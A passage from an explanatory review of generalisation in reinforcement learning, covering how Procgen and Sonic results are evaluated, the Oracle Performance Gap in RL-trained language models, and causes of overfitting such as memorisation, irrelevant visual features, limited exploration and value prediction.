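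Six of the eleven report a running average of test episodes collected while training continues. That average mixes results from several versions of the policy, so it does not measure any single version. The code treats training and test levels alike in every case. Keshari does not claim that any published number is wrong. The audit covers only released code, and a paper may have used other scripts.

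The experiments also used weak agents, which averaged 0.19 on held-out levels on Procgen's normalised scale after 8 million steps, partly because Keshari left out the usual rescaling of rewards. The two action rules differ most when a policy spreads its probability over several actions, so the choice of rule should matter less for well-trained agents whose policies strongly favour one action. The study covers one algorithm and half of Procgen's games, mostly with six runs per game, which was too few to establish whether the BigFish and BossFight agents scored above the floor. Keshari also settled on the analysis plan only after seeing initial results.

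Scoring above the floor set by random play shows that a policy learned something that works on new levels, but not that it plays them well. Dodgeball's sampled policies scored significantly above this floor but slightly below the blind policy.

### A vanishing gap in language models

Researchers now also use reinforcement learning to train language models on problems with checkable answers. The model is the policy, each problem is a context, and a correct final answer earns a reward of 1. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the generalisation gap almost disappears in this setting.

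Their measure is not the usual gap. They trained one copy of a model on a benchmark's training set and another copy, the *oracle*, on the test set itself. They then scored both copies on the test set and calculated the *Oracle Performance Gap*:

OPG = (oracle's score − ordinary model's score) / oracle's score.

A large value means that a model benefits greatly from practising on the test problems. The table shows the percentage of questions that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, answered correctly. MATH and DeepScaler contain competition mathematics, GSM8K contains school word problems, and HeadQA contains questions from Spanish medical exams.

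| Benchmark | Before reinforcement learning | Trained on training set | Trained on test set | OPG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 68.80 | 74.04 | 74.00 | −0.05% |
| GSM8K | 88.40 | 91.72 | 91.87 | 0.16% |
| DeepScaler | 35.70 | 42.36 | 42.64 | 0.66% |
| HeadQA | 52.24 | 75.20 | 75.60 | 0.53% |

The result was similar for a smaller Qwen model and Llama-3-8B, with another training algorithm, and on three other question-answering benchmarks. Chen and colleagues conclude that keeping test problems unseen no longer makes a test informative. They argue that if a model gains nothing from training on the test set, the set probably contains little that a model could not learn from the training set. Even a tenth of the MATH training set was enough to bring the 7B model to 73.6%.

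For contrast, they trained the same models by supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate written solutions, and the OPG ranged from about 5% to 36%. Supervised training also damaged the models, which complicates this comparison. On MATH, the 7B model fell from 68.8% to 42.0% after training on the training set, and even its oracle reached only 64.2%. On HeadQA, the supervised oracle's score matches the untrained model's to two decimal places at both model sizes, which may be a reporting error.

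Chen and colleagues also looked for failures that the ordinary test sets had missed. They trained models on 2,000 closely related problems and tested them on five sets of 80 problems, each less similar to the training problems than the last. The trained 7B model scored 7.25 points higher than its untrained version on the most similar set, but 2.5 points lower, or about two problems, on the least similar. In another test, they changed a familiar rule, for example by telling the model to add and subtract before multiplying and dividing. The 7B model's accuracy fell from 74.8% on standard problems to 41.2%. They report this test only for models already trained with reinforcement learning, so it does not show whether that training caused the weakness.

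### Other explanations for the result

Perfect generalisation would also produce an OPG near zero, because a model that learned everything it needed from the training set would gain nothing from practising on the test problems. An OPG near zero therefore doesn't show whether the model generalised perfectly or the test was uninformative, and several other explanations are possible.

The oracle may have trained too briefly to memorise the test set. Chen and colleagues trained for five passes through the data and kept the version with the best validation score. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) describes a run of 20 passes on the MATH training set with a related model. After the fifth pass, the point at which Chen and colleagues ended their own training, success on the training problems rose from 68.69% to 77.06%, while the score on separate problems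 levelled off at around 72%. The ordinary gap therefore widened by about 8 points. *RLoop* (2025) also reports that training rewards and validation performance diverge.

Chen and colleagues' own data contain signs of an ordinary gap. A 7B model they trained only on the hardest of five levels of MATH problems scored 64% on those problems, against 52% for the untrained model. On held-out problems of the same level, a model trained on the same data scored 52.5%, against 50% for the untrained one. Most of the improvement seems not to have carried over, though the comparison is rough because the held-out test was small and the researchers selected the two trained models differently.

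Another possibility is that this kind of training changes a few recurring decisions, which a model could learn from almost any set of problems. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, compared a model before and after reinforcement learning on 120 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. Training raised its accuracy from 10.0% to 19.3%. They then let the original model write the answers, but used the trained model's next word or word fragment wherever the two models' first choices differed. This changed about 4% of positions and recovered 90.5% of the improvement. Making the original model begin with "Alright" recovered 35%. Fixed rules for inserting words such as "Wait" did not reproduce the rest, so the later decisions probably depend on the problem.

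The models may also have been trained on the test problems before reinforcement learning began. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models the first 60% of the text of problems from MATH-500, a 500-problem test set. Qwen2.5-7B completed 21.2% of them word for word, a version specialised in mathematics completed 54.6%, and Llama3.1-8B completed 3.8%. If both copies of a model have already been trained on many of the test problems, the oracle's extra practice helps it less.

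Chen and colleagues reject leaked data as an explanation because both trained copies beat the untrained model. But training could make a model better at retrieving what it had memorised. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), random rewards raised the MATH-500 score of the mathematics version of Qwen2.5 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Researchers still disagree about whether memorised problems explain the gain from random rewards. The two trained copies of Llama-3-8B scored 43.75% and 43.82% on MATH. Leakage is a poor explanation for that result if Llama-3-8B had memorised as little as its successor.

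A small gap can also be genuine, and there is some theory to support this. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, start from the idea that a change to a model which fits into very few bits cannot store the answers to many problems. For rewards of 0 or 1, their basic result guarantees, with probability at least 1 − δ, that

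accuracy on new problems ≥ accuracy on training problems − (1 + 1/√n) · √[(C ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(2/δ)) / 2m].

Here C is the size in bits of the compressed change to the model, m is the number of training problems, and n is the number of answers sampled per problem. Suppose m is 450,000, n is 64 and δ is 0.05. For a change of 6,000 bits, the guarantee limits the drop in accuracy on new problems to about 8 percentage points. For a change of a million bits, the limit is 99 points, so the guarantee is useless.

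Zhu and colleagues compressed their training enough to get useful guarantees in mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, while keeping 84–97% of the accuracy of ordinary training. Much of what reinforcement learning adds can therefore fit into a change too small to store the training set. The guarantees apply only to new problems from the same distribution as the training problems.

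The gaps are large again outside that distribution. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained each language-model agent in one of five interactive environments and tested it in all five. A 7B model trained in a simulated online shop improved by 57.9 points there and by an average of 4.8 points in the other four. When the same model was trained instead in BabyAI, a grid world, it improved by 21.8 points there, but its score in the shop fell from 28.6 to 10.3.

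Together, these results support a narrower conclusion than the one Chen and colleagues draw. After a short period of reinforcement learning, a held-out set from the same source as the training problems may not distinguish between models. Whether a problem is unseen still matters when training runs longer or the test comes from a different source.

### What a report needs to state

Keshari recommends several of the following items, and the language-model studies suggest the rest. A reader can interpret a generalisation gap if the report states:

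- the training score and the test score, with the number of levels and episodes behind each, which also limits how low a failure rate the test can support
- the random floor on both sets of levels or, for a pretrained language model, its scores before reinforcement learning
- whether the policy sampled its actions or took the likeliest one, with the same rule on both sets
- which version of the policy produced the scores, how long it had trained and how the researchers selected it
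- how the test contexts relate to the training contexts, and which random seeds selected the levels
- the number of separate training runs, and the statistical tests that the researchers chose before analysing the results
- for a pretrained model, any evidence that the test problems appeared in its earlier training data.

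## Why policies fail on environments close to those they were trained on

Many different policies can get the same high score on a set of training levels, but only some of them work on new levels. Researchers have found four reasons why training may produce a policy that fails on new levels: the network memorises levels, relies on irrelevant parts of the image, is trained in too few situations, or learns details of each level to predict future rewards.

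### Memorising levels

A network that can recognise a level can, in principle, store the right actions for it. Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues measured how much networks can store this way in *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018). In their mazes, an agent collects objects with positive rewards and avoids objects with negative ones. The maximum return is 2.1 in every maze, and running out of time subtracts 1 point.

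One study trained agents on 10 to 10,000 mazes and tested them on others. In further runs, the sign of each object's reward was flipped with some probability in the training mazes, while the test mazes kept their normal rewards. The maze's seed determined the flips, so the rewards were the same whenever the agent returned to a maze. When the flip probability is 0.5, an object's appearance does not predict its reward, and an agent can do well in training only by memorising which objects are good in each maze.

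The table gives average returns for convolutional networks in the simplest type of maze. Each figure is the average for the three agents with the best training scores.

| Training mazes | Normal rewards, training | Normal rewards, test | Random rewards, training | Random rewards, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1 | −0.1 | 2.1 | −0.6 |
| 100 | 2.1 | 1.2 | 2.1 | −0.6 |
| 1,000 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | −0.1 |
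| 10,000 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 1.2 | −0.1 |

The networks memorised random rewards for 1,000 mazes almost perfectly. But after training on 1,000 normal mazes, the same kind of network played new mazes almost perfectly. The ability to memorise therefore doesn't make a network generalise badly when it can learn a regularity instead.

A network's design affects whether it finds that regularity. A convolutional network applies the same pattern detectors everywhere in the image, so what it learns about an object in one corner also applies in another, whereas a fully connected network has to learn about each position separately. Fully connected networks trained on 100 and 1,000 normal mazes scored 2.1 on those mazes in both cases, but only 0.9 and 1.6 respectively on new ones. A larger convolutional network was better than the fully connected one both at memorising 10,000 random mazes and at playing new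 normal ones.

Memorisation also depends on the task. *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning* (2018) applied a similar test to control tasks with continuous states. In one task, the network could not memorise the random rewards even with only 100 training seeds. It kept learning the true reward until the rewards were completely random.

Zhang and colleagues also tried sticky actions and random starting positions. Training with these methods improved test scores slightly, but the agents still fitted random rewards almost perfectly. The methods also failed to expose overfitting when used only to evaluate agents on their training mazes, since agents that did badly on new mazes still scored highly. A repeated action moves the agent only slightly off its usual route, and a convolutional policy can normally recover from that.

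The main remedy is to train on more levels. About 1,000 were enough in the simplest of these mazes, while Cobbe and colleagues' agents needed several thousand in CoinRun and tens of thousands in RandomMazes. A generator can supply as many levels as needed, but *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation* (2018) warns that agents may then overfit to the kind of level it produces.

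The random-reward experiment proves that networks can memorise levels, but not that memorisation explains every failure after training on a small set. Adding levels also breaks up accidental patterns that a policy might rely on, such as a background that appears only where jumping is the right action.

### Relying on irrelevant features of the picture

Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, found this kind of pattern in the *Sonic* benchmark. They made saliency maps, which mark the parts of an image that most influence a network's output. The maps highlighted the scoreboard, which includes a timer, and background objects such as clouds. The timer is a good indicator of the character's progress because the levels are largely deterministic. The background also moves backwards as the character moves forwards.

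A saliency map shows only that a feature influences the policy, so the researchers also changed what the agent could see. An agent that saw only the scoreboard still reached the training target of 5,000 points. When they covered the scoreboard with a black rectangle during ordinary training, the average test score rose from 1,052 to 1,141 for Nature-CNN and from 1,130 to 1,250 for IMPALA-CNN, with a standard deviation of 40 between runs. This is direct evidence that relying on the scoreboard reduced test scores, though only by about a tenth. They did not test the clouds this way, so the evidence about the clouds is only correlational.

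To isolate the mechanism, Song and colleagues built control problems in which levels differ only in irrelevant features. In the simplest version, the observation is two lists of numbers computed from the state s. One list is U s, where the matrix U is the same in every level. The other is V_c s, where each level c has its own random matrix V_c. Either list contains everything the agent needs, because UᵀU and V_cᵀV_c are both the identity matrix. Suppose the best action is P s. With one training level, the following policy is then optimal for every value of α:

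action = α P Uᵀ(U s) + (1 − α) P V_cᵀ(V_c s) = P s.

In a new level d, the second list becomes V_d s, and the second term gives the wrong action because V_cᵀV_d is not the identity matrix. All the policies have the same training score, but only the one with α = 1 works in every level. For a one-step version of the problem, Song and colleagues proved that gradient descent from random starting weights necessarily leaves a generalisation gap.

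In longer simulations, the gap grew roughly with the square root of the number of irrelevant features. Adding linear layers reduced it, although a stack of linear layers can't represent anything a single one can't. The extra layers must therefore have changed which of the equally good policies gradient descent found. This may partly explain why larger networks generalise better in CoinRun and Procgen.

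Two experiments from 2025 support the same explanation in full games, and both altered the feature itself. Blüml and colleagues kept the Pong paddle motionless, and Trumpp and colleagues shifted the fish.

### On-policy, off-policy and unreachable states

An agent's actions determine the data it trains on. As it improves, it spends more of its time on routes that already work. A small mistake on a new level can then lead to a situation it has hardly practised, where another mistake is more likely.

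Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, studied this in Amidar, an Atari game similar to *Pac-Man*. The player earns points by walking along the line segments of a grid while avoiding five enemies. They divide the game's states into three classes:

- **On-policy states** are those the trained agent has more than a negligible chance of reaching by following its own policy.
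- **Off-policy states** are those that some other policy could reach from the normal starting position, but the agent's own policy practically never does.
- **Unreachable states** are valid states that no policy could reach from the normal starting position.

Witty and colleagues call good performance in these classes repetition, interpolation and extrapolation. Interpolation and extrapolation here don't refer to values inside or outside a training range.

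They produced off-policy states by letting the agent take over partway through a game played by a person or another agent, or by making it take 10 or 20 random actions. They produced unreachable states by rebuilding the game so that they could change one element before play began. They moved an enemy or the player, removed enemies, added a line segment, or filled in up to four segments.

A DQN agent with several later improvements did worst when some segments were already filled in or the player started elsewhere. It mostly stood still and often ended the game without walking along any segment. In one example, filling in one segment cut its reward to about a tenth, although the board was closer to completion.

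Agents trained from the outset with filled-in segments reached 77% of the ordinary agent's normal score, and agents trained with different starting positions reached 90%, so these changes had not simply made the game too difficult. Agents trained with enemies removed reached only 14%, so the comparison can't rule out difficulty as the explanation for that change.

The most effective remedy was to begin every training game with 50 random actions. This nearly doubled total reward in games taken over from people and in all the tests with unreachable states, and agents trained this way beat the ordinary one in every condition. Making the fully connected layers smaller also improved generalisation. Training until the score levelled off slightly reduced it compared with stopping earlier.

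Random starting positions had helped much less in Zhang and colleagues' mazes, probably because their test mazes had new layouts, whereas Amidar's grid stays almost the same. Changing the starting position only lets the agent see more of a maze it already knows.

### Exploration during training

Random starting actions are a crude way to make an agent explore. In *On the Importance of Exploration for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Kolter and Raileanu (2023) tested exploration without a neural network. Their agent starts every training episode in the same corner of a 5 by 5 grid, with the goal at the other end of the same side. It earns 2 points for reaching the goal and loses 0.04 for every other step. In the test, the agent starts from another corner.

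The agent stores a separate estimate Q(s, a) of future reward for each action in each square, so nothing it learns about one square carries over through a similar appearance. One version usually takes the action with the highest estimate and occasionally takes a random one. The other version picks the action that maximises

Q(s, a) + c √(log t / N(s, a)),

where t is the number of steps so far, N(s, a) is how often the agent has tried that action in that square, and c controls how much it explores. Actions that the agent has rarely tried get a large bonus.

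Both versions quickly became optimal from the training corner. From the test corner, the version with the bonus reliably found the best route, while the version without it did worse and varied greatly between runs. The researchers ran each setting 100 times and chose the best settings by test score. The experiment used no neural network or images, so neither can explain the difference.

However, the agent can reach every test square in this grid during training, so it can practise the exact situations it will face, which it cannot do for a new Procgen level. Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2023), in *The Role of Diverse Replay for Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning*, tested both reachable and unreachable situations in a small grid of four rooms. They trained DQN agents on 40 starting situations for 500,000 steps and kept all the experience for training. The agents differed only in how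 long the probability of random actions took to fall from 1 to 0.01, which ranged from 50,000 steps to the whole run.

More exploration hardly changed the training score, but it helped agents do better both from new positions in familiar layouts and in layouts they had never seen. With the usual way of sampling past experience, test scores began to fall when training continued after exploration had ended, because varied experience made up a shrinking share of the data. Sampling evenly over all the state-action pairs the agent had tried prevented this decline.

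*Explore-Go* (Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues, 2024) uses a cross-shaped grid with the goal at its centre to explain why visiting more of each training layout should help an agent in a new one. In each of four training tasks, the agent starts on a different arm and the background has a different colour. An agent that only takes the best route always goes down when the background is one colour and left when it is another, so colour alone predicts the right action. Once the agent has visited every arm against every background, colour no longer predicts the right action, and the agent has a reason to use its position instead.

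Explore-Go begins each training episode with a random number of exploratory steps and trains the main policy only on the steps that follow. In the cross-shaped grid, with up to eight random steps, it learned more slowly than ordinary PPO but did significantly better when tested on new background colours. Too little exploration can therefore cause a policy to rely on irrelevant features.

The results in Procgen are less clear. Explore-Go used a separate agent, trained to seek novelty, for up to 200 steps at the start of each episode. Test scores did not differ significantly from PPO's in 11 of the 16 games. They appeared better in BigFish, Plunder and StarPilot and slightly worse in Chaser and Ninja, with only five runs per game. Weltevrede and colleagues suspect that the exploring agent was not very good at finding new situations. In the three games where scores seemed to improve, other objects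 move even when the player does little.

Jiang and colleagues had more success with EDE, which trains several copies of the network's final layers to predict the range of returns each action may bring. If the copies' predictions for an action differ, this suggests that the agent lacks experience with it, so EDE favours such actions. On Procgen's easy setting, EDE's median test score was almost three times that of QR-DQN, a version of DQN that also predicts a range of returns.

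The EDE result doesn't isolate the effect of exploration on generalisation, because better exploration can also help an agent learn its training levels, and a higher training score often brings a higher test score. The type of exploration also matters. Two DQN variants that explored wherever returns were uncertain, whatever the cause, did worse than plain DQN. This is partly because some of that uncertainty comes from not knowing which level the agent is in, and more practice doesn't remove that part.

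### Predicting value and choosing actions

PPO trains a network to choose actions and to predict the *value* of a state, meaning the discounted reward the agent will collect from there. PPO uses this prediction to determine whether an action was better or worse than expected. In agents that play from images, the two tasks usually share most of the network's layers.

Suppose two CoinRun levels start with identical platforms but different backdrops, and the character should run right in both. If the coin is 50 steps away in one level and 500 in the other, the starting values are about 95% and 61% of the coin's reward, with the discount that Cobbe and colleagues used. The network can predict both values accurately only by using the backdrop to tell the levels apart. Training for value prediction therefore pushes the layers shared by the policy and value function to encode a detail that is useless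 for choosing actions and may mislead the policy on a new level.

Raileanu and Fergus (2021), in *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, separated the two tasks. Their method, DAAC, has one network for the policy and another for the value. *Automatic Intrinsic Reward Shaping for Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) sets out the two objectives. The policy network maximises

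PPO's policy objective + entropy bonus − (A(s, a) − Â)²,

and the value network minimises

(V(s) − V̂)².

V̂ is the discounted return that the agent collected after state s. A(s, a) is the policy network's prediction of the *advantage*, which is how much better an action is than the policy's average choice in that state. Â is an estimate of the same quantity, calculated using the value network. Predicting the advantage still gives the policy network more information about the task, but the distance to the coin affects all the actions in a state in much the same way, so it largely cancels out of the advantage. Raileanu and Fergus could also train the value network for more passes over each batch of experience, since it tolerated more reuse of data than the policy network.

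Jiang and colleagues chose IDAAC, an extended version of DAAC, as the strongest existing method on Procgen for their 2023 comparison. DAAC separates the networks, predicts advantages and changes how often each network trains, so its success supports the explanation but doesn't rule out others. DQN and similar methods cannot separate the two tasks in this way, because their policy picks the action with the highest predicted value. Jiang and colleagues argue that predicting a range of returns instead of a single number helps these methods avoid overfitting their value estimates.

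*Generalization in offline RL* (Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer, 2026) reports an experiment from July 2026 that changed only the values a network had to learn. The paper studies *offline* reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed set of recorded experience. Algorithms for this setting often use *pessimism*, which means deliberately giving low values to actions that are missing from the data. Some researchers had argued that pessimism should be as mild as possible because too much of it harms generalisation.

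The test case is a simulated arm with a shoulder and an elbow. The shoulder sits somewhere on a circle, and the hand has to reach the centre. Rotating the scene does not change which joint movements are right. The network was trained on four shoulder positions, 90 degrees apart, and tested on positions all around the circle. Target values were symmetric if they were the same for a scene and its rotated copies, and asymmetric if they differed. In the table, 1 is the maximum return, and the amount of pessimism is the largest difference between a target and the true value.

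| Pessimism | Symmetric, training | Symmetric, test | Asymmetric, training | Asymmetric, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.76 | 0.98 | 0.76 |
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.51 | 0.23 |

The comparison is clearest at a pessimism of 1, where both kinds of target produced perfect behaviour in training, but the network with asymmetric targets lost about a third of its return in new positions. The last row is weaker evidence about generalisation because the network with asymmetric targets also did badly in training.

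Weltevrede and colleagues also proved that, for infinitely wide networks, symmetric targets can give optimal test performance with high probability, however pessimistic they are, if the target for the best action exceeds the others by a large enough margin. They also constructed cases in which mild but asymmetric pessimism is certain to generalise worse than extreme symmetric pessimism.

This experiment supports the idea behind DAAC, because arbitrary differences in values between environments reduced generalisation even when the best action stayed the same. It used artificial targets and one simple arm, so it does not show how much value prediction harms agents in Procgen.

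### Data augmentation

Data augmentation, one of the techniques Cobbe and colleagues tried in CoinRun, makes the training data more varied by altering observations in ways that should not change the correct action. It can break the correlation between an irrelevant feature and the correct action without requiring new levels.

The 2026 study compared ways of doing this with data recorded from a single shoulder position. The researchers rotated the observations by multiples of 90 degrees and tested the arm at all angles. One method trains the policy on both the original and the rotated observations. Another trains it on the original data but adds a *consistency loss*, which penalises the policy when its outputs for an observation and its rotated copy differ. The table gives test returns for IQL, an offline algorithm, with data of three quality levels.

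| Recorded behaviour | No augmentation | Rotated copies | Consistency loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0.49 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Mixed | 0.34 | 0.68 | 0.96 |
| Suboptimal | 0.32 | 0.61 | 0.85 |

With expert data, both methods nearly solved the problem. The consistency loss had a large advantage when the data were worse, perhaps because it makes the policy treat rotated scenes alike even when it chooses poor actions. Applying the loss to the last hidden layer instead of the output removed most of that advantage. The final layer could still respond to differences between rotated scenes.

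Augmentation works only if the designer knows which changes are harmless. Recolouring the background of a Heist level is safe, but recolouring the keys is not, because the player matches keys to locks by colour. Weltevrede and colleagues used a rotation that exactly matches the structure of their task, and left open whether the result holds for noise or random image filters. Altering images also does not teach a policy what to do in situations it has never encountered, or how to walk on a more slippery floor.

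### Domain randomisation

In *domain randomisation*, the simulator picks new values for properties such as friction, mass or camera position at the start of each training episode. The policy has to work across the whole range, so it cannot depend on one exact value.

In *Investigating Generalisation in Continuous Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zhao, Sigaud and colleagues (2019) tested standard algorithms on simulated robots after adding noise or changing properties such as the robot's mass. Performance was generally poor, and choosing algorithms by their training scores led to the wrong choice for the test conditions. The paper distinguishes overfitting to the particular samples seen in training from *domain shift*, where test conditions come from a different distribution. Training on more samples from the same simulator reduces the overfitting but not the domain shift.

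Domain randomisation can prepare a policy for some domain shift, but only in the properties that the designers thought to vary and within the ranges they chose. Zhao and colleagues point out that nobody can predict and model every condition a robot will meet. A few variations are not enough either, because a policy can overfit to them.

The method also needs a simulator with adjustable properties and full access to what happens in each episode. *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Usaratniwart, Gao and colleagues, 2026) considers a developer who can train in a few environments and receives only a total score from the others. For example, a company might let an outside team test a security agent on a copy of its network without revealing what the agent did there.

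GERS searches for a training reward that leads to good scores in a set of validation environments. It proposes several modified rewards, trains a policy with each in the few accessible environments, and scores the policies in the validation environments with the original reward. It then continues from the best policy and proposes new rewards based on the scores. In MuJoCo tasks, ordinary PPO scored highly in training but much lower in test environments with different physics. GERS did about as well in test environments as in training, and its results were comparable to those of domain randomisation trained on both the accessible and validation environments.

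GERS still needs many validation environments that resemble the test environments, and only removes the need for access to their internal workings. Its success also shows that a policy's sensitivity to changed physics depends partly on the training reward.

### How the causes fit together

Experiments that changed one thing at a time support all four causes, but to different degrees. The evidence on exploration is the clearest, because the grid experiments changed how agents collected or reused experience while training scores stayed about the same. It is weaker for complex games, where the Procgen results were mixed. Covering the scoreboard in a real game gave direct evidence for the role of irrelevant features, though the effect was modest. The random-reward mazes show that agents can memorise. The evidence for interference from value prediction comes from a method that made several changes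 and from a simple simulated arm.

Other findings are only correlations. In Amidar, the agent did worst in states whose internal representations were far from those seen in training, and it overestimated the value of states outside its usual routes. Each of these could be a cause of failure or a result of the agent never having trained in those states.

The four explanations largely overlap. For example, a backdrop that appears in only one training level is an irrelevant feature, but a network can use it to recognise the level, recall stored actions and predict how much reward remains. If the agent explores too little, the backdrop may also predict the right action.

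Researchers disagree about how exploration helps. Jiang and colleagues argue that its benefits go beyond better internal representations, and their grid agent had no such representation to improve. In the four-room experiment, Weltevrede and colleagues froze the early layers of trained networks and trained new later layers on a narrow set of situations. Networks originally trained with more exploration still generalised better, so the advantage lay in the frozen layers. Both explanations can be right, since exploration lets an agent practise states it will meet again and also gives a network better data for learning useful features.

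The location of those features may explain a puzzling result from Amidar. When Witty and colleagues froze only the convolutional layers and retrained the rest for enemies that moved differently, the agents that had explored more did not do consistently better. In the four-room networks, the convolutional layers alone did not preserve the advantage either, because it depended on the fully connected layer after them.

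If the causes overlap, combining remedies may improve generalisation by less than the sum of their separate gains. Cobbe and colleagues saw this in CoinRun when they combined three regularisation techniques. Jiang and colleagues expect exploration to complement other remedies, because it changes the data and not only how the network learns from them. None of these studies varied all four causes in the same environment, so they cannot show how much each cause contributes to a particular agent's failure.

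## Adaptation: performance after a limited amount of new experience

A policy that fails on its first attempt at a new level may still master it by learning from the failure. Tests of adaptation measure this improvement by letting the network change during the test, which Cobbe and colleagues did not allow in CoinRun.

### The adaptation curve

Suppose an agent plays K episodes in a new environment c and can learn from each one. Let R_k(c) be its expected return in episode k. The average over the held-out environments is

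J_k = E_c[ R_k(c) ], for k = 1, 2, ..., K.

The agent's *adaptation curve* is a graph of J_k against k, though the horizontal axis can also show time steps or actions. The *adaptation budget* is the amount of experience the test allows, here K episodes. J_1 is the zero-shot score. Later points depend on the learning method as well as the starting policy, so two agents that start with identical networks can have different curves.

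To rank agents, a researcher usually has to reduce each curve to one number. In an environment where the highest possible return is 100, a hypothetical agent A scores 60 in each of four episodes, while a hypothetical agent B scores 30, 60, 80 and 90.

| Budget | Total, A | Total, B | Last episode, A | Last episode, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 episode | 60 | 30 | 60 | 30 |
| 2 episodes | 120 | 90 | 60 | 60 |
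| 3 episodes | 180 | 170 | 60 | 80 |
| 4 episodes | 240 | 260 | 60 | 90 |

A leads on the first episode and on the three-episode total, by 180 to 170. A fourth episode reverses the ranking by total return, putting B ahead by 260 to 240. Even with a budget of three episodes, the ranking depends on whether the early episodes count, because B leads on the final episode.

The appropriate measure depends on how much early failures matter. If a delivery robot has to start work as soon as it arrives in a new building, every dropped parcel matters, so total return is a sensible measure. If its owner can let it practise overnight before months of work, its return after practice matters more.

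The improvement from the first episode to the last, J_K − J_1, is a poor measure on its own. B improves by 60 points, but so does an agent that starts at 0 and ends at 60, and that agent never scores higher than A. Like a generalisation gap, the improvement depends partly on the starting score. A flat curve is also ambiguous. A may be unable to learn, but its curve would also be flat if 60 were the highest possible return.

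A researcher can also fix the level of performance and measure how much experience the agent needs to reach it. B needs three episodes to reach 80, and A does not reach it within the budget. The *Sonic* benchmark fixes the amount of experience and measures return, while the more recent ARC-AGI-3 sets a goal and counts the actions an agent takes to achieve it.

### A million steps on each Sonic level

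Nichol and colleagues designed the *Sonic* benchmark to measure how well agents adapt to each test level within a million steps. The games group their levels into zones, and levels in the same zone share objects and textures. The researchers chose 11 of the 58 levels for testing by randomly picking zones with more than one level, then holding back one random level from each. The test levels therefore contain mostly familiar objects in new layouts.

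An agent earns reward for moving right. Reaching the end of a level is worth 9,000 points, plus a bonus that falls from 1,000 points for an instant finish to zero after 4,500 time steps. An episode ends when the character reaches the end, loses a life or has played for 4,500 steps, about five minutes. Moving right isn't always best. In one level of Labyrinth Zone, the player has to go back to the left, and an average player needs 20 to 30 seconds to get past the place where the detour began. During training, the researchers therefore rewarded their neural-network agents only for getting further right than before, so that they lost no reward by backtracking.

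The agent cannot carry anything over from one test level to another. Nichol and colleagues wanted a test easier than zero-shot play but harder than one with unlimited practice. Existing algorithms could make some progress in a million steps. With unlimited time, there would be no strong reason to expect an agent to need earlier training on other levels.

Because the score averages all the episodes on a level, the early ones count. However, an episode lasts at most 4,500 steps, so an agent plays at least 222 episodes on each level. The first episode therefore contributes less than half a percent of the score, and failing it completely would barely lower the average.

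Averaging over episodes also gives short episodes as much weight as long ones. Suppose an agent plays for one million steps. In the first half, it loses a life 500 steps into each episode, which ends the episode with 1,000 points. In the second half, it survives for the full 4,500 steps and scores 5,000 points per episode. It plays 1,000 short episodes and about 111 long ones, so its average score is 1,400. Weighting each episode by its length would give 3,000.

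The researchers tested PPO and Rainbow, a version of DQN with several later improvements, both from scratch and after *joint training*, in which a single policy learns to play all 47 training levels. They then *fine-tuned* the jointly trained policy on each test level by continuing to update its weights. The table gives the benchmark score and the score at the end of the million steps.

| Player | Average over all episodes | At the end |
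|---|---|---|
| PPO from scratch | 1,489 | 1,755 |
| JERK, a script without a neural network | 1,904 | 2,307 |
| Rainbow from scratch | 2,749 | 3,706 |
| Rainbow after joint training | 2,969 | 3,704 |
| PPO after joint training | 3,128 | 3,926 |
| People | 7,438 | not reported |

Joint training roughly doubled PPO's overall score and raised it on ten of the 11 levels. The exception was a level of Star Light Zone, where the jointly trained agent averaged 1,445 points and the agent that started from scratch averaged 2,134. The jointly trained agent was still slightly ahead by the end, at 2,637 against 2,519. Its earlier training seems to have slowed its learning at first without limiting its eventual performance, though each figure comes from only three runs.

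Rainbow gained much less from joint training. Its average score rose by 8%, little more than the variation between runs, and its final score did not change. At most, joint training gave Rainbow a faster start, and a benchmark that counted only the final episodes would have shown no benefit.

The difference in score between the pretrained PPO agent and one trained from scratch shows that the pretrained agent learned something useful from the other 47 levels. A rising curve alone wouldn't show this, because any working learning algorithm should improve over a million steps.

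JERK improves without using the screen as input. It runs right, jumping at random, and turns back for a while if it stops making progress. It stores the sequence of actions that took it furthest in each attempt, and sometimes replays the sequence with the best average return. The probability of a replay rises from 25% at the start to 100% when three-quarters of the budget has been used. This schedule depends on knowing the budget in advance, and with twice the budget JERK would explore for twice as long.

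The human score comes from four people, who practised on the training levels for two hours and then played each test level for one hour. The agents had about 18 hours of game time on each test level, but jointly trained PPO beat the human average on only one, in Green Hill Zone. Before the test, joint training took hundreds of millions of steps, and every 100 million steps is about 77 days of continuous play. The people had far less practice at these games, but they had a lifetime of other experience.

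### Training that helped only after practice

Nichol and colleagues also tested PPO at intermediate stages of joint training. They measured how well each version scored on the test levels without further training and when they fine-tuned it under the usual rules.

The zero-shot score rose little after the first few million steps of joint training, while the score with fine-tuning kept rising until about 50 million steps. After that, the agent still improved on the training levels but the test score stopped rising, which the researchers interpret as the start of overfitting.

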